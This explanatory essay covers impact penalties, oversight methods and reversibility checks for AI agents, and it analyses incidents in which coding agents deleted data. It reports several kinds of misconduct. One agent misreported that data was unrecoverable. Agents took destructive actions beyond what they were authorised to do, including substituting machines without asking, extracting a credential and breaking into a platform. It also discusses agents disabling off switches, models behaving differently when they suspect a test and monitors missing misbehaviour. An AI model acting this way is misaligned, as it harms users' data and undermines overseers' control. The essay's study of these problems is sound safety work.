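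Two features of the training are meant to prevent deceptive predictions. First, the training data distinguish claims from facts, so "the vendor wrote that this patch is safe" shows what the vendor wrote but doesn't establish that the patch is safe. Second, the training never rewards a prediction for what happens after someone uses it, so it gives the predictor no direct incentive to influence events.

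The guardrail compares the odds of harm if the system gives an answer with the odds if it withholds one. If withholding the answer carries a 1% risk and giving it carries a 2% risk, the odds roughly double, a difference of about 0.7 in log-odds. The guardrail withholds the answer when this difference exceeds a threshold. Comparing the two risks is useful when doing nothing is also dangerous, for example when a disk is about to fill up. But a rise in risk from one in a billion to one in a hundred million is a larger difference, about 2.3, even though both risks are tiny.

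Bengio and colleagues proved in 2026 that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that remains dangerous despite this guardrail. To cause the kind of harm they consider, a predictor would have to underestimate risks in a coordinated way across many questions. Nothing in the training directly favors such predictors. The proof assumes that they are very rare among all possible predictors, and the researchers support this assumption with separate arguments. They specify what the system for separating claims from facts must do, but they don't give an algorithm for it.

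The result doesn't cover misuse of an honest predictor, or mistakes the predictor makes because it has too little data or computing power. If nothing in the data suggested that the accounting firm's backup skipped old folders, an honest predictor could rate the deletion as low-risk, and the guardrail would allow it.

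## Can an agent avoid damage that nobody thought to forbid?

A guardrail's list of policies may leave out the kind of harm the disk agent did when it deleted the accounting firm's folder. An impact penalty doesn't need such a list, because it applies to any change to the world beyond what the task requires. The best-known versions measure change by the options the agent loses. Once the folder is gone, the agent can't search it, copy it, send it to the client or restore it. If the penalty for losing those options is large enough, the agent will leave the folder alone, even though nobody has told it what the folder contains.

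*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes reward design as a repeated game. Designers write a reward, the agent acts on it, and the designers correct the reward when they see a mistake. This works only while the agent can still do what the designers wanted. If a factory robot has broken an expensive machine, no corrected reward will let it make the right product. An agent that keeps many options open will probably preserve the one its designers turn out to need.

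### Counting the states an agent can still reach

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare the current state with a baseline. In this context, a baseline is the course of events against which the penalty measures change, such as what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. For each possible state s, R(x; s) measures how easily the agent could get from state x to s. It is 1 if the agent is sure to be able to get there and 0 if it can't, and a discounted version falls as the number of steps rises. Relative reachability is the average, over all states s, of

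max(0, R(baseline; s) − R(current; s))

Suppose a server holds ten folders, each of which is either intact or gone forever. That makes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible states, and the agent can reach all of them at the start. Deleting one folder puts half of them out of reach, so the penalty is 0.5 without discounting. Deleting all ten leaves only one state within reach, so the penalty is 0.999.

A simpler measure depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline. Its penalty is 1 after any irreversible change, whether the agent has broken one vase or a hundred, so an agent that has to do something irreversible has no reason to limit the damage. Krakovna and colleagues tested this on a small grid where an agent had to push a box out of its way. Pushing the box in either direction prevented an exact return to the starting state, but one direction also wedged it permanently in a corner. Agents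 with the simpler penalty took the shorter route and wedged the box, while those with relative reachability took the longer one.

The penalty discourages damage without forbidding it. Krakovna and colleagues describe one agent that can save a moment by breaking a vase in its path, and another that has to break eggs to make an omelette. If the penalty is the right size, the first agent walks around the vase and the second still breaks the eggs.

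### Attainable utility preservation

Relative reachability compares every state with every other, which is about a million pairs for the ten folders and far too many for a real server. It also treats all folders alike, so client records count for no more than old installation files. Attainable utility preservation (AUP), the method of Turner and colleagues, uses a set of auxiliary goals instead of individual states. Each goal has its own reward, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could earn on goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The agent's score for an action is

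R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)| ÷ ΣQᵢ(s, nothing)

where R is the task reward, "nothing" is the option of not acting, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the disk agent has two auxiliary goals, one that rewards finding old documents and one that rewards running old programs. If it does nothing, it could earn 10 on the first and 8 on the second. With λ = 3, its choices score as follows:

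| Action | Task reward | Total change in auxiliary values | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the folder | 0.8 | 6 | 0.8 − 3 × 6/18 = −0.2 |
| Archive the folder, then delete the original | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 − 3 × 1/18 ≈ 0.53 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent archives the folder first, even though neither auxiliary goal mentions clients or the firm's legal duties. AUP replaces the list of harms, but the agent still has to predict consequences accurately. If it wrongly believes that a backup exists, it will expect deletion to change the auxiliary values very little, and it will delete the folder.

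### Early tests in small worlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid worlds. In each, the agent could earn 1 point for its task, and the researchers subtracted 2 points from its performance score if it caused a particular side effect. They did not tell the agent about this penalty. The auxiliary goals were random. They also tested versions of AUP with one design choice changed.

| Agent | Wedging a crate in a corner | Bumping into a person | Disabling its off switch | Putting a rescued vase back in danger | Blocking a pallet that others are moving |
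|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Failed | Failed | Failed | Avoided | Avoided |
| AUP | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | Avoided | Avoided | Failed | Avoided | Failed |
| AUP, compared with never having acted | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided | Failed | Avoided |
| AUP, counting only losses | Avoided | Avoided | Failed | Avoided | Avoided |
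| Relative reachability, compared with never having acted | Avoided | Avoided | Failed | Failed | Avoided |

AUP used 30 random goals by default, but five were enough in the crate test. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that the ability to achieve one goal tends to rise and fall with the ability to achieve others. All the agents in the table except the one with no penalty planned ahead with a perfect model of their world. A version of AUP that learned without a model failed the off-switch test.

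In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) then introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells live, die and spread according to simple rules. They thought impact measures needed more research to work in large, changing worlds. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tried AUP on four SafeLife tasks. The agent earned rewards for building or removing certain cells, and the researchers measured how much it disturbed green patterns that didn't affect its reward. Its single auxiliary goal came from a small network trained to compress what the agent saw while moving at random.

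| Task | Side effects, compared with an agent without a penalty | Task reward, compared with the same agent |
|---|---|---|
| Build cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build cells among more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Remove cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% |

A cruder penalty, for every cell that differed from its starting value, protected the green patterns better than AUP did in the second and third tasks but earned less reward. In the last task, where cells kept changing by themselves, it usually earned no reward, so AUP's main advantage was in that task. However, the researchers tested each agent on the same levels it had trained on, and side effects tended to increase with the number of levels. They also note that an AUP agent can make serious mistakes while it is still learning.

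### Compared with what?

The choice of baseline determines what the agent tries to prevent. If the penalty compares the world with its starting state, the agent has a reason to stop anything from changing. In a test by Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt carried a plate of sushi to a hungry customer. Agents with this baseline and either relative reachability or the AUP measure took the sushi off the belt to keep the customer from eating it, which would be irreversible. A disk agent might lock old drafts so that the staff can't overwrite them.

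Comparing the world with one in which the agent never acted removes this problem, since the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But it can lead the agent to undo its own good work. Suppose the firm asks the disk agent to rescue a folder from an automatic purge, and the agent moves the folder to safety and receives its reward. The folder would soon have been deleted if the agent had done nothing, so the agent is penalized for as long as the folder survives. It can end the penalty by putting the folder back in the queue for deletion. This is the failure in the vase column of the table.

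AUP therefore compares, at each step, taking an action with doing nothing for that step. Once the agent has rescued the folder, the rescue is part of the baseline, so the agent gains nothing by reversing it.

This stepwise comparison can miss delayed harm. Suppose the agent moves a folder to a recycle bin that empties after thirty days. On the first day, the folder is easy to recover, so the agent's options hardly change. On the thirtieth day, the bin empties whether or not the agent acts, so the baseline includes the loss too. The model-free agent failed the off-switch test for a similar reason. With the discount factor that Turner and colleagues used, a goal that gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on is worth up to 250. But disabling the switch changed this value by only 1, because an agent that waited one step could still disable the switch on the next.

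The remedy is to simulate the future in which the agent takes its action and then does nothing, and compare it with the future in which it skips the action too. Turner and colleagues compared the two futures at a single later step, nine steps into the test, which would miss the bin emptying on day 30. Krakovna and colleagues average over all later steps, with weights that shrink by a factor of γ per step. If emptying the bin lowers an auxiliary value from 10 to 5 and γ is 0.99 per day, the weighted average is 10 − 5 × 0.99³⁰, or about 6.3. The agent is therefore penalized for the loss of 3.7 on the day it moves the folder.

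But the agent may now fail to fix problems it has caused. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent receives the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door afterwards doesn't reduce that penalty. AUP can make this worse because it also penalizes gains. If the disk agent pauses the nightly backup while it moves some files, restarting the backup improves its future options, so AUP penalizes restarting the backup but not leaving it off.

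*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, writing as Vika, 2020) describes the difficulty as a trade-off between penalizing delayed effects and avoiding the incentive to offset them. One proposal is to allow all offsetting but keep rewarding the agent for as long as its task stays done, so that it won't put the vase back on the belt. Lindner and colleagues object that the agent might then tolerate harm in the finished state, that many tasks have no clear end, and that continuing reward gives the agent a reason to resist being switched off. They suggest using a causal model to protect whatever follows from completing the task while letting the agent reverse its other effects. The backup would then come back on, but someone would have to supply the causal model.

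Doing nothing is also a poor baseline when it would be disastrous, as it is for a moving car. Krakovna and colleagues point out that, with this baseline, a self-driving car on a winding road would get no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats, because if it had done nothing, it would have crashed and spilled the coffee anyway. Following the road would be a better baseline, but that kind of default has to be defined separately for each kind of task.

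### Why charge for gains?

Penalizing an agent for becoming more capable of achieving its goals can discourage it from disabling its off switch. An agent that expects to be switched off can achieve nothing afterwards, so disabling the switch greatly increases what it can achieve. A penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage this. In the table, the AUP agent disabled the switch when its penalty counted only losses and left it alone when the penalty counted changes in both directions. Krakovna and colleagues found the same pattern with relative reachability when they compared outcomes with what would have happened if the agent had never acted.

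The same rule could discourage an agent from seizing resources it doesn't need. An AXRP podcast interview with Krakovna (2021) gives the extreme example of an AI system that takes control of the power supply or the world's computers to achieve its objective. But the rule also penalizes useful improvements. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that finds a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air while doing another job. People would want it to go ahead, but an impact penalty would discourage it.

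### Many small harms

AUP penalizes each step but doesn't limit the total damage. Suppose each deletion removes 1% of the disk agent's remaining options and earns a reward of 0.05. With λ = 3, the penalty is 0.03, so every deletion is worthwhile. After 100 deletions, only 37% of the agent's original options remain. The total penalty is 3, compared with about 1.9 for losing the same 63% at once, but the agent has earned 5 in reward. A cap on the running total would limit the damage, but it would eventually stop even an agent that had only done a lot of harmless work.

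An agent could also have something else do the damage. If it schedules a script that deletes old folders every night, it is penalized at most once, when it schedules the script, because after that the deletions happen even if the agent does nothing. Looking further ahead makes that initial penalty more accurate, provided the forecast is good. A more capable helper program is harder to deal with, because it might keep the agent's auxiliary values steady while changing everything else.

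### Whose options count?

AUP measures what the agent could still do, which is not always what matters to other people. If the disk agent moves confidential files to a public folder, it can move them back a minute later, so a penalty based on its ability to find documents or run programs would be close to zero. But a stranger may have copied the files by then, which would irreversibly harm the firm's clients.

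Better auxiliary goals could help. Turner and colleagues suggest training an agent on several related tasks, then using them as auxiliary goals for a more ambitious one. A factory robot that had learned to handle vases, clean floors and operate machines would be penalized for anything that made those jobs harder. For the disk agent, one goal might be to keep client records private. But if developers add a goal for each thing they want to protect, they are again listing harms.

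If the goals are random, nobody has to write the list, but the results are unpredictable. In SafeLife, one auxiliary goal worked well and more than two worked poorly. This surprised Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli because extra goals had helped in the small grid worlds.

A measure that ignores human values also doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant that is penalized for each kilogram of waste it releases. The plant might use a process that releases a small amount of poison over one that releases a larger amount of oxygen. Changing λ doesn't help, because the measure itself is wrong. An impact penalty that includes some human values could still be useful if those values are much easier to specify than everything people care about.

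### When the task is supposed to change a lot

Sometimes the purpose of a task is to remove options, as when the firm wants to wipe an old server before selling it. With λ = 3, an action that destroys everything the auxiliary goals depend on incurs a penalty of 3, so the agent will take it only for a larger reward. In the grid worlds, reaching the goal ended the run and removed every auxiliary option, so agents with λ above 1 never finished a task worth 1 point.

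If a reward is large enough to justify a big change, the agent has little reason to limit extra damage within the same action. For example, if wiping the server takes away 90% of the agent's options, a script that also destroys the backups can add at most another 0.3 to the penalty.

The right value of λ depends on which alternatives the agent has. In the original example, archiving the folder scores best for any λ between 0.36 and 12.6. If the firm has no archive drive, the agent deletes the folder when λ is below 2.4 and does nothing when λ is higher. Developers often start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that this can take an agent straight from doing nothing to doing harm. In SafeLife, the agent became more cautious when researchers raised the final λ from 0.1 to 0.5, and at higher values it stopped moving.

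Penalizing side effects may work less well for an agent that predicts consequences in more detail. In a chaotic world, almost any action eventually changes the weather somewhere, so an agent that can predict this incurs a penalty for almost anything it does. The penalty then has to be weak enough to permit ordinary actions, which may make it too weak to prevent serious harm.

### Replacing value functions with overseers

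AUP needs a value for each auxiliary goal after each possible action, and nobody can calculate these exactly for a language model with access to a firm's computers. Calibrated Collective Oversight, the method of Overman and Bayati, replaces them with scores from any source, such as smaller language models or simple safety checks. The agent rates how useful each action would be, and each overseer gives the action its own score. The agent then chooses the action with the highest value of

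usefulness − λ × Σ|overseer's score for the action − overseer's score for the baseline action|

The baseline action is a cautious default, such as doing nothing. Suppose three overseers each score the disk agent's options out of 10, one for recoverability, one for privacy and one for relevance to the task. Leaving the folder alone gets 10 from each. Deleting it gets 2, 9 and 8, which differ from the baseline scores by a total of 11. Archiving it gets 9 from each, for a total difference of 3. If the agent rates the usefulness of deleting at 8, archiving at 7 and doing nothing at 0, it deletes the folder when λ is below 0.125 and archives it when λ is between 0.125 and 2.33.

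The overseers score the harm they expect from an action, and the conformal rule adjusts λ after each action based on the harm that occurred, so developers don't have to choose λ. If λ started at zero, as it did in the experiments, the disk agent would delete the first folder regardless of the overseers' scores.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on two games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventures in which players can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the games, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each choice for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The baseline was the choice with the fewest ethical violations, and a violation counted as a loss only if a less harmful choice was available. They averaged the results over ten runs of 100 steps per game.

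| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343 |
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435 |

The weaker models restrained the stronger one, and violation rates stayed fairly close to the targets. A target of 15% did not reduce reward in the first game, but even that target reduced it by about a fifth in the second. Sonnet labelled which choices were violations, so the rates depend on its judgement.

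The guarantee covers the long-run rate of harm, not any single action. Overman and Bayati say the method is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes. If reports of harm can arrive up to D steps late, the bound on total harm grows by D. Suppose a disk agent deletes 2,000 folders in the three weeks before a client complains. With that delay, the bound allows up to 2,000 additional harms, each as bad as the worst loss on the scale.

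The method also can penalize a harmful action only if at least one overseer scores it differently from the baseline. Otherwise the penalty is zero, and no value of λ will prevent the action. In the MACHIAVELLI test, each overseer checked for one named kind of wrongdoing, so the method lost part of AUP's original advantage, that nobody had to name the harm.

The penalty counts differences in both directions here too, so it also discourages actions that an overseer considers much kinder than the baseline. With AUP, counting both directions discouraged the agent from disabling its off switch. The benefit is less clear when the scores are ratings of honesty or fairness.

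### Checking for a way back

A more direct approach is to check, before the agent acts, whether anyone could undo the action. Kovalenko and Redchych gave each tool a fixed label. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses labels that can depend on the current state. A person writes the labels for every tool that changes something, and the software uses them to search for a sequence of steps that would reverse the proposed action.

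| Kind of action | Disk example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Another tool can reverse it exactly | Moving a folder | The author's confidence in the label, up to 1 |
| Reversible if a condition holds now | Deleting a folder that has a current backup | The same confidence if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool can partly make up for it | Replacing a file when only last week's version is recoverable | Confidence × (1 − loss) |
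| Uses something up for good | Overwriting an only copy | 0 |
| Has effects outside the system | Emailing a file to a client | 0 |

The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks the action if that score is below 0.80 or if it finds no way to reverse the action. An action with a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 10% scores 0.855 and can go ahead. The search uses labels and records, so it adds no language model calls, and a developer can see which step caused a refusal. But POLAR doesn't carry out the reversal to check that it works.

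Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six language models in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. In the airline tasks, POLAR raised the average task reward by 0.11 to 0.18 for the four weaker models and lowered it for the two stronger ones. Reward improved in eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. In the shop tasks, reward fell for five of the six models, including a drop from 0.455 to 0.213 for GPT-OSS-120B. Most of the actions POLAR blocked in the shop tasks were returns, exchanges and cancellations, which customers may have been entitled to request.

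These rewards measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, and nobody labelled the 1,745 blocked actions as harmful or harmless. The airline gains may also have come mostly from refusing to act, rather than from searching for ways to undo actions. A simpler version of the system accepted only exact reversals, and it blocked almost every change because none of the airline's tools had one. For the one model tested, this version raised the reward by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system.

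POLAR can also ask the user for consent instead of blocking an action. This seems more sensible when a customer wants a refund, but Kang and colleagues have no reliable comparison of the two approaches. Asking for consent wouldn't help with an action that passes the check. For example, moving a confidential file to a public folder could score 1 because another move reverses it, unless the person who wrote the labels had thought about who might read the file in the meantime.

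## What do data losses caused by coding agents show?

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR only in simulated businesses, but coding agents already work on real computers, where they have deleted files and databases that people needed. These losses can have different causes, each with a different remedy. The agent may have mispredicted what a command would do, or it may have predicted the result but given the damage too little weight. People may also have given the agent permissions it didn't need.

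### Four cases

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported on X that Replit's coding agent had deleted his live database during a freeze, when the agent was supposed to change nothing. The agent told him he couldn't restore the data, but he could. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones. The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had the access it needed to delete the database. Its false claim about recovery was also dangerous, because a customer who believed it might have given up on data that still existed.

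The startup PocketOS lost its production database in 2026 while using the coding tool Cursor with the model Claude Opus 4.6. According to index.vn's *Nine seconds of disaster*, the agent used an access key to send a delete command to the hosting company Railway, which carried it out immediately without asking for confirmation. Railway stored the backups with the original data, so the command deleted those too, and the only remaining backup was three months old. The command would have passed a reversibility check that only tested whether a recent backup existed.

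PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, asked the agent to explain its actions. It listed the rules it had broken, including "do not perform irreversible actions if the user did not request them." Evidently, an agent can quote a rule and still not follow it. But the agent wrote this explanation after the event, in answer to a question, so it is weak evidence of why the agent ran the command. The agent also listed a rule against guessing. If it did guess what the command would delete, the main failure may have been a wrong prediction, and it could have deleted the data even if it valued them highly. Whether or not it guessed, a confirmation step or a separate backup could have prevented most of the damage.

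OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. Ticong (2026) reported in *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* that within about a week, three developers had described separate losses of local files or live data. One said that the damage began after the agent had finished its task.

OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux then described what the company had found in a handful of reports, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. Most often, the user had given OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, full access to the computer, with no sandbox and no automatic review of its commands. The model tried to set $HOME, a variable that normally holds the location of the user's home folder, to a temporary folder, then deleted the home folder by mistake. This could happen, for example, if the new value applied to one command but not the next.

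If Sottiaux's explanation is right, wrong predictions caused these deletions, and a larger penalty for losing files would have done little to prevent them. Suppose the agent is 99.99% sure that the folder is temporary. With the rewards from the disk example, deletion is worth 1 − 100 × 0.0001 = 0.99. A penalty ten times larger lowers this only to 0.9, so the agent still deletes the folder. Having the agent print the folder's location first, or running it in a sandbox that can't change the home folder, would help more.

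A fourth case, from inside OpenAI, looks more like a failure of valuation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a user who authorized Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers). Sol couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one machine might be gone. Sol may have wrongly predicted that the user would accept the substitutes, but an agent that gave enough weight to losing someone's work would have taken a minute to ask.

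### How common are these losses?

Nobody outside the companies can calculate a loss rate from such reports. People who lose a database are much more likely to post about it than people whose agent worked normally, and outsiders don't know how many sessions agents have run. Three losses would be alarming in 10,000 sessions but might be fewer than people would cause by mistake in 100 million.

The number of reports also depends on publicity. In March, a user reported in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* (2026) that GPT-5.4, again with full access, had deleted files from the desktop and several project folders. Nobody has independently confirmed the report, but it suggests that the problem may have begun before Sol. Interest in a new flagship model could explain some of the attention in July.

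Incident databases can make tentative reports look more certain. Ticong wrote that the model had "allegedly" exceeded its task and that no single flaw had been confirmed. But the AI-generated summary in the OECD incident monitor's entry, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), described incidents that "affected users globally". Treating the two accounts as separate evidence would count the same losses twice.

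Prevented losses leave even less of a record. If a sandbox stops an agent from deleting a home folder, the developer may see an error message and keep working. Incident reports are therefore better for learning how a loss happened than for measuring how many losses a safeguard prevents.

### Training agents not to overwrite data

In one OpenAI test of destructive behavior, a coding agent must finish a task without disturbing changes and data that the testers have planted in its workspace. The testers know exactly what the agent should preserve, so the information about harm comes from the test's design.

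Before GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave its models extra cautious instructions to help them avoid overwriting data. It trained the GPT-5.6 models to avoid this without such instructions and to work more independently. Terra and Luna are smaller models in the same family as Sol.

| Model (higher scores are better) | Avoids overwriting | Avoids overwriting and completes the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
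| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

OpenAI describes Sol's avoidance score as slightly below GPT-5.5's, but if the scores are shares of attempts, the failure rate rose from 12% to 17%, an increase of about 40%. The combined score does not reflect this increase because Sol completed the task in 53% of the attempts where it avoided overwriting, compared with 50% for GPT-5.5. The test was deliberately difficult, so users would not see these failure rates.

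This test is also a poor match for the home-folder deletions. An agent could preserve every planted change it noticed and still delete the wrong folder because it was mistaken about a variable. Another test, which measures whether models ask for confirmation when operating a computer, also gave little warning, with general scores of 0.94 for GPT-5.5 and 0.93 for Sol.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a different test for the next generation, so its results can't be added to the table above. Agents worked in realistic email, messaging, browsing, project management and sales applications. The tasks included ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, but each had a safe solution. The researchers ran the test with and without a written policy on when the agent must ask for approval. Users get this policy by default.

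| Share with an unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive action, without the policy | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Destructive action, with the policy | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Any unintended outcome, without the policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Any unintended outcome, with the policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |

For destructive actions, giving Sol the policy worked as well in this test as replacing it with Astra. Astra's advantage was clearer for other kinds of harm, such as unauthorized purchases. The zeros are hard to interpret without the number of attempts. For example, by the rule of three, zero in 500 attempts would be compatible with a true rate of up to 0.6%. These results are from September 2026 and don't cover the newer models in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which appeared in November.

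### Replaying old work with a new model

Tests built around a known danger can miss other harms a model could cause. Deployment simulation starts from ordinary use instead. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), researchers take recent conversations with an existing model, remove the last response from each and have the new model write a replacement. Another model labels any unwanted behavior in the replacements. The researchers use the labels to forecast how often each behavior will occur after release, then compare the forecast with the rate in actual use.

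OpenAI tried this on about 1.3 million conversations from several versions of GPT-5. For GPT-5.4, the researchers recorded forecasts for 20 kinds of behavior before release. Across all the versions, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a behavior forecast to occur 10 times per 100,000 messages might occur about 7 or 15 times. Some forecasts were off by much more. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the method correctly predicted 92% of the time whether a problem would become more or less common.

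Coding agents are harder to simulate because their commands change files and other systems. Rerunning those commands on live systems could cause the damage that the researchers want to predict, so a language model simulates the tools' responses instead. It can consult the original run, the code as it was at the time, records of earlier tool responses and read-only connections to other services. When the model had these resources, a judge that had to pick the real run from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart. That rate was 11.6% when the model lacked these resources.

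Before releasing Sol, OpenAI used this method to compare Sol with GPT-5.5 on coding work done by OpenAI employees. A monitor rated each simulated response from 0 to 4 for severity. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling a monitoring system. The simulation indicated that Sol would take such actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when employees used Sol, and suspected that Sol's greater persistence was part of the cause.

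The forecast was therefore right about the direction of change inside OpenAI. The July reports are consistent with it, but without usage totals we can't tell whether the rate also rose for customers. The method is probably better at predicting unauthorized actions, such as deleting substitute virtual machines, than mistakes like the home-folder deletions. The monitor judged the reasoning that the model wrote as it worked, and an agent that wrongly believes it is deleting a temporary folder may write nothing suspicious.

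Rare losses can also escape the simulation. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

### What is a correct forecast worth?

A forecast prevents harm only if someone acts on it. Qian and colleagues found that agents often failed to benefit from accurate simulations, and a developer can have the same problem. If OpenAI would have released Sol the same way regardless of the simulation's results, the forecast prevented no losses at release.

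OpenAI published the result and advised users to supervise Sol's coding work, especially on long tasks, which gave careful users a chance to protect themselves. But a user who lets an agent work unattended for hours may never read a system card, and supervising the agent uses up some of the time it was supposed to save. OpenAI could also have acted on the forecast by delaying the release, limiting Sol's permissions or requiring a sandbox.

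Releasing a model despite such a forecast may be reasonable. OpenAI considered the absolute rate of severe actions low. In a later simulation, Sol received 73 flags at level 3 or above in 54,218 tasks, or about one per 743 tasks. If each task gives the user one unit of benefit, the severe actions outweigh the total benefit only if they do more than about 743 units of harm each on average. An unwanted but reversible change to a settings file would do far less harm than that. The loss of a company's only database could do far more, and the time saved by other users wouldn't help that company.

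At the same rate, a developer who gave Sol ten tasks a day would see a flagged action about once every 74 working days. This is only an illustration, because OpenAI's employees use the model differently than customers do, and most flagged actions may not involve deletion.

In September 2026, by contrast, OpenAI withheld another model because it didn't stay within the scope of its tasks, Kobie (2026) reported in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. Withholding the model protected customers from any harm it would have caused, although nobody can count the deletions this prevented. It also denied them the model's benefits.

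### What changed after July?

OpenAI updated Sol in ChatGPT on August 6, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) notes that coding users still had the July version in Codex. Larger changes came with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes how the company added stronger protections against unauthorized actions and restarted a large training run that it had paused under new safety requirements.

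Many of the changes followed a different incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI tightened its isolation of models during development and required them to pass alignment tests before employees could use them. It trained Astra on examples of good judgment in agent work and penalized unauthorized actions during training. It also began monitoring all of Astra's tool use when customers run it. If customers now lose fewer files, it will be hard to tell which of these changes helped.

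The deployment simulation gives a cleaner comparison because both models continued the same 54,218 tasks. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this reduction, which has a 95% confidence interval of about 30% to 69% if the flags are treated as independent. GPT-6 Sol, a less capable model in the same generation, received 42 flags in 50,319 tasks, compared with 66 for its predecessor. The models used their own system prompts (standing instructions from the developer), so the reductions may not come entirely from training.

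Neither Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol received a level 4 flag, which marks a harmful action as part of a broader misaligned plan. Even with no such flags in 54,218 tasks, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 18,000.

The halving may have occurred because Astra suspected a test and behaved better. Its written reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When the researchers excluded tasks where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags than Sol.

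The monitor may also miss a larger share of Astra's harmful actions than of Sol's. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning generally contained less evidence of misbehavior than Sol's. In a separate test of destructive actions, this gap remained even when the two models' reasoning was equally long. If the monitor caught all of Sol's severe actions but only half of Astra's, the true numbers would be 73 for Sol and 68 for Astra, and nearly all of the improvement would disappear. No evidence shows a difference that large, and OpenAI's tests suggest that highly destructive actions are often obvious from the commands alone.

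Fewer severe flags also don't necessarily mean fewer deletions, because level 3 covers many kinds of behavior. None of the four examples OpenAI published from Astra's simulation involved deleting data. In one, Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages. Flags for credential searches became more common with Astra. This is relevant to data loss because the PocketOS agent needed a key to send its command.

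*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the uneven improvement across tests fits a "whack-a-mole approach", in which training removes particular misbehaviors but leaves their cause in place. The post points out that some tests showed near-total improvement while severe flags only halved, and says that flags at levels 1 and 2 were almost equally common in the two models. But OpenAI reports that flags at those levels fell from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%, a 30% reduction. The improvement is still uneven, but weakening a common cause without removing it could also produce this pattern, since some tests are harder than others.

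## Can training on lesser harms teach caution about an unprecedented catastrophe?

OpenAI could respond to the July deletions because they hadn't destroyed the company. Suppose a later version of the disk agent manages its developer's own computers, which hold the only copies of the training data, the logs and the agent itself. If the agent wipes everything and puts the developer out of business, nobody will be left to train it not to do that again, however large an update the policy-gradient formula would give.

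Two policies can choose the same action in every situation that has come up so far and differ only in one that hasn't, where one policy asks for help and the other wipes the computers. Both have earned the same rewards, so past penalties, however large, can't favor the careful one. How the training generalizes determines which policy the developer ends up with. If the agent is careful in the new situation, its caution must have transferred from something else, such as smaller losses, simulated disasters or written accounts of what can go wrong.

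Collecting more experience of lesser harms doesn't solve this problem. Pooled logs can reveal a harm that one deletion in 100,000 causes, but only because the developer survives the harm and can read the logs afterward.

### Staging the disaster in training

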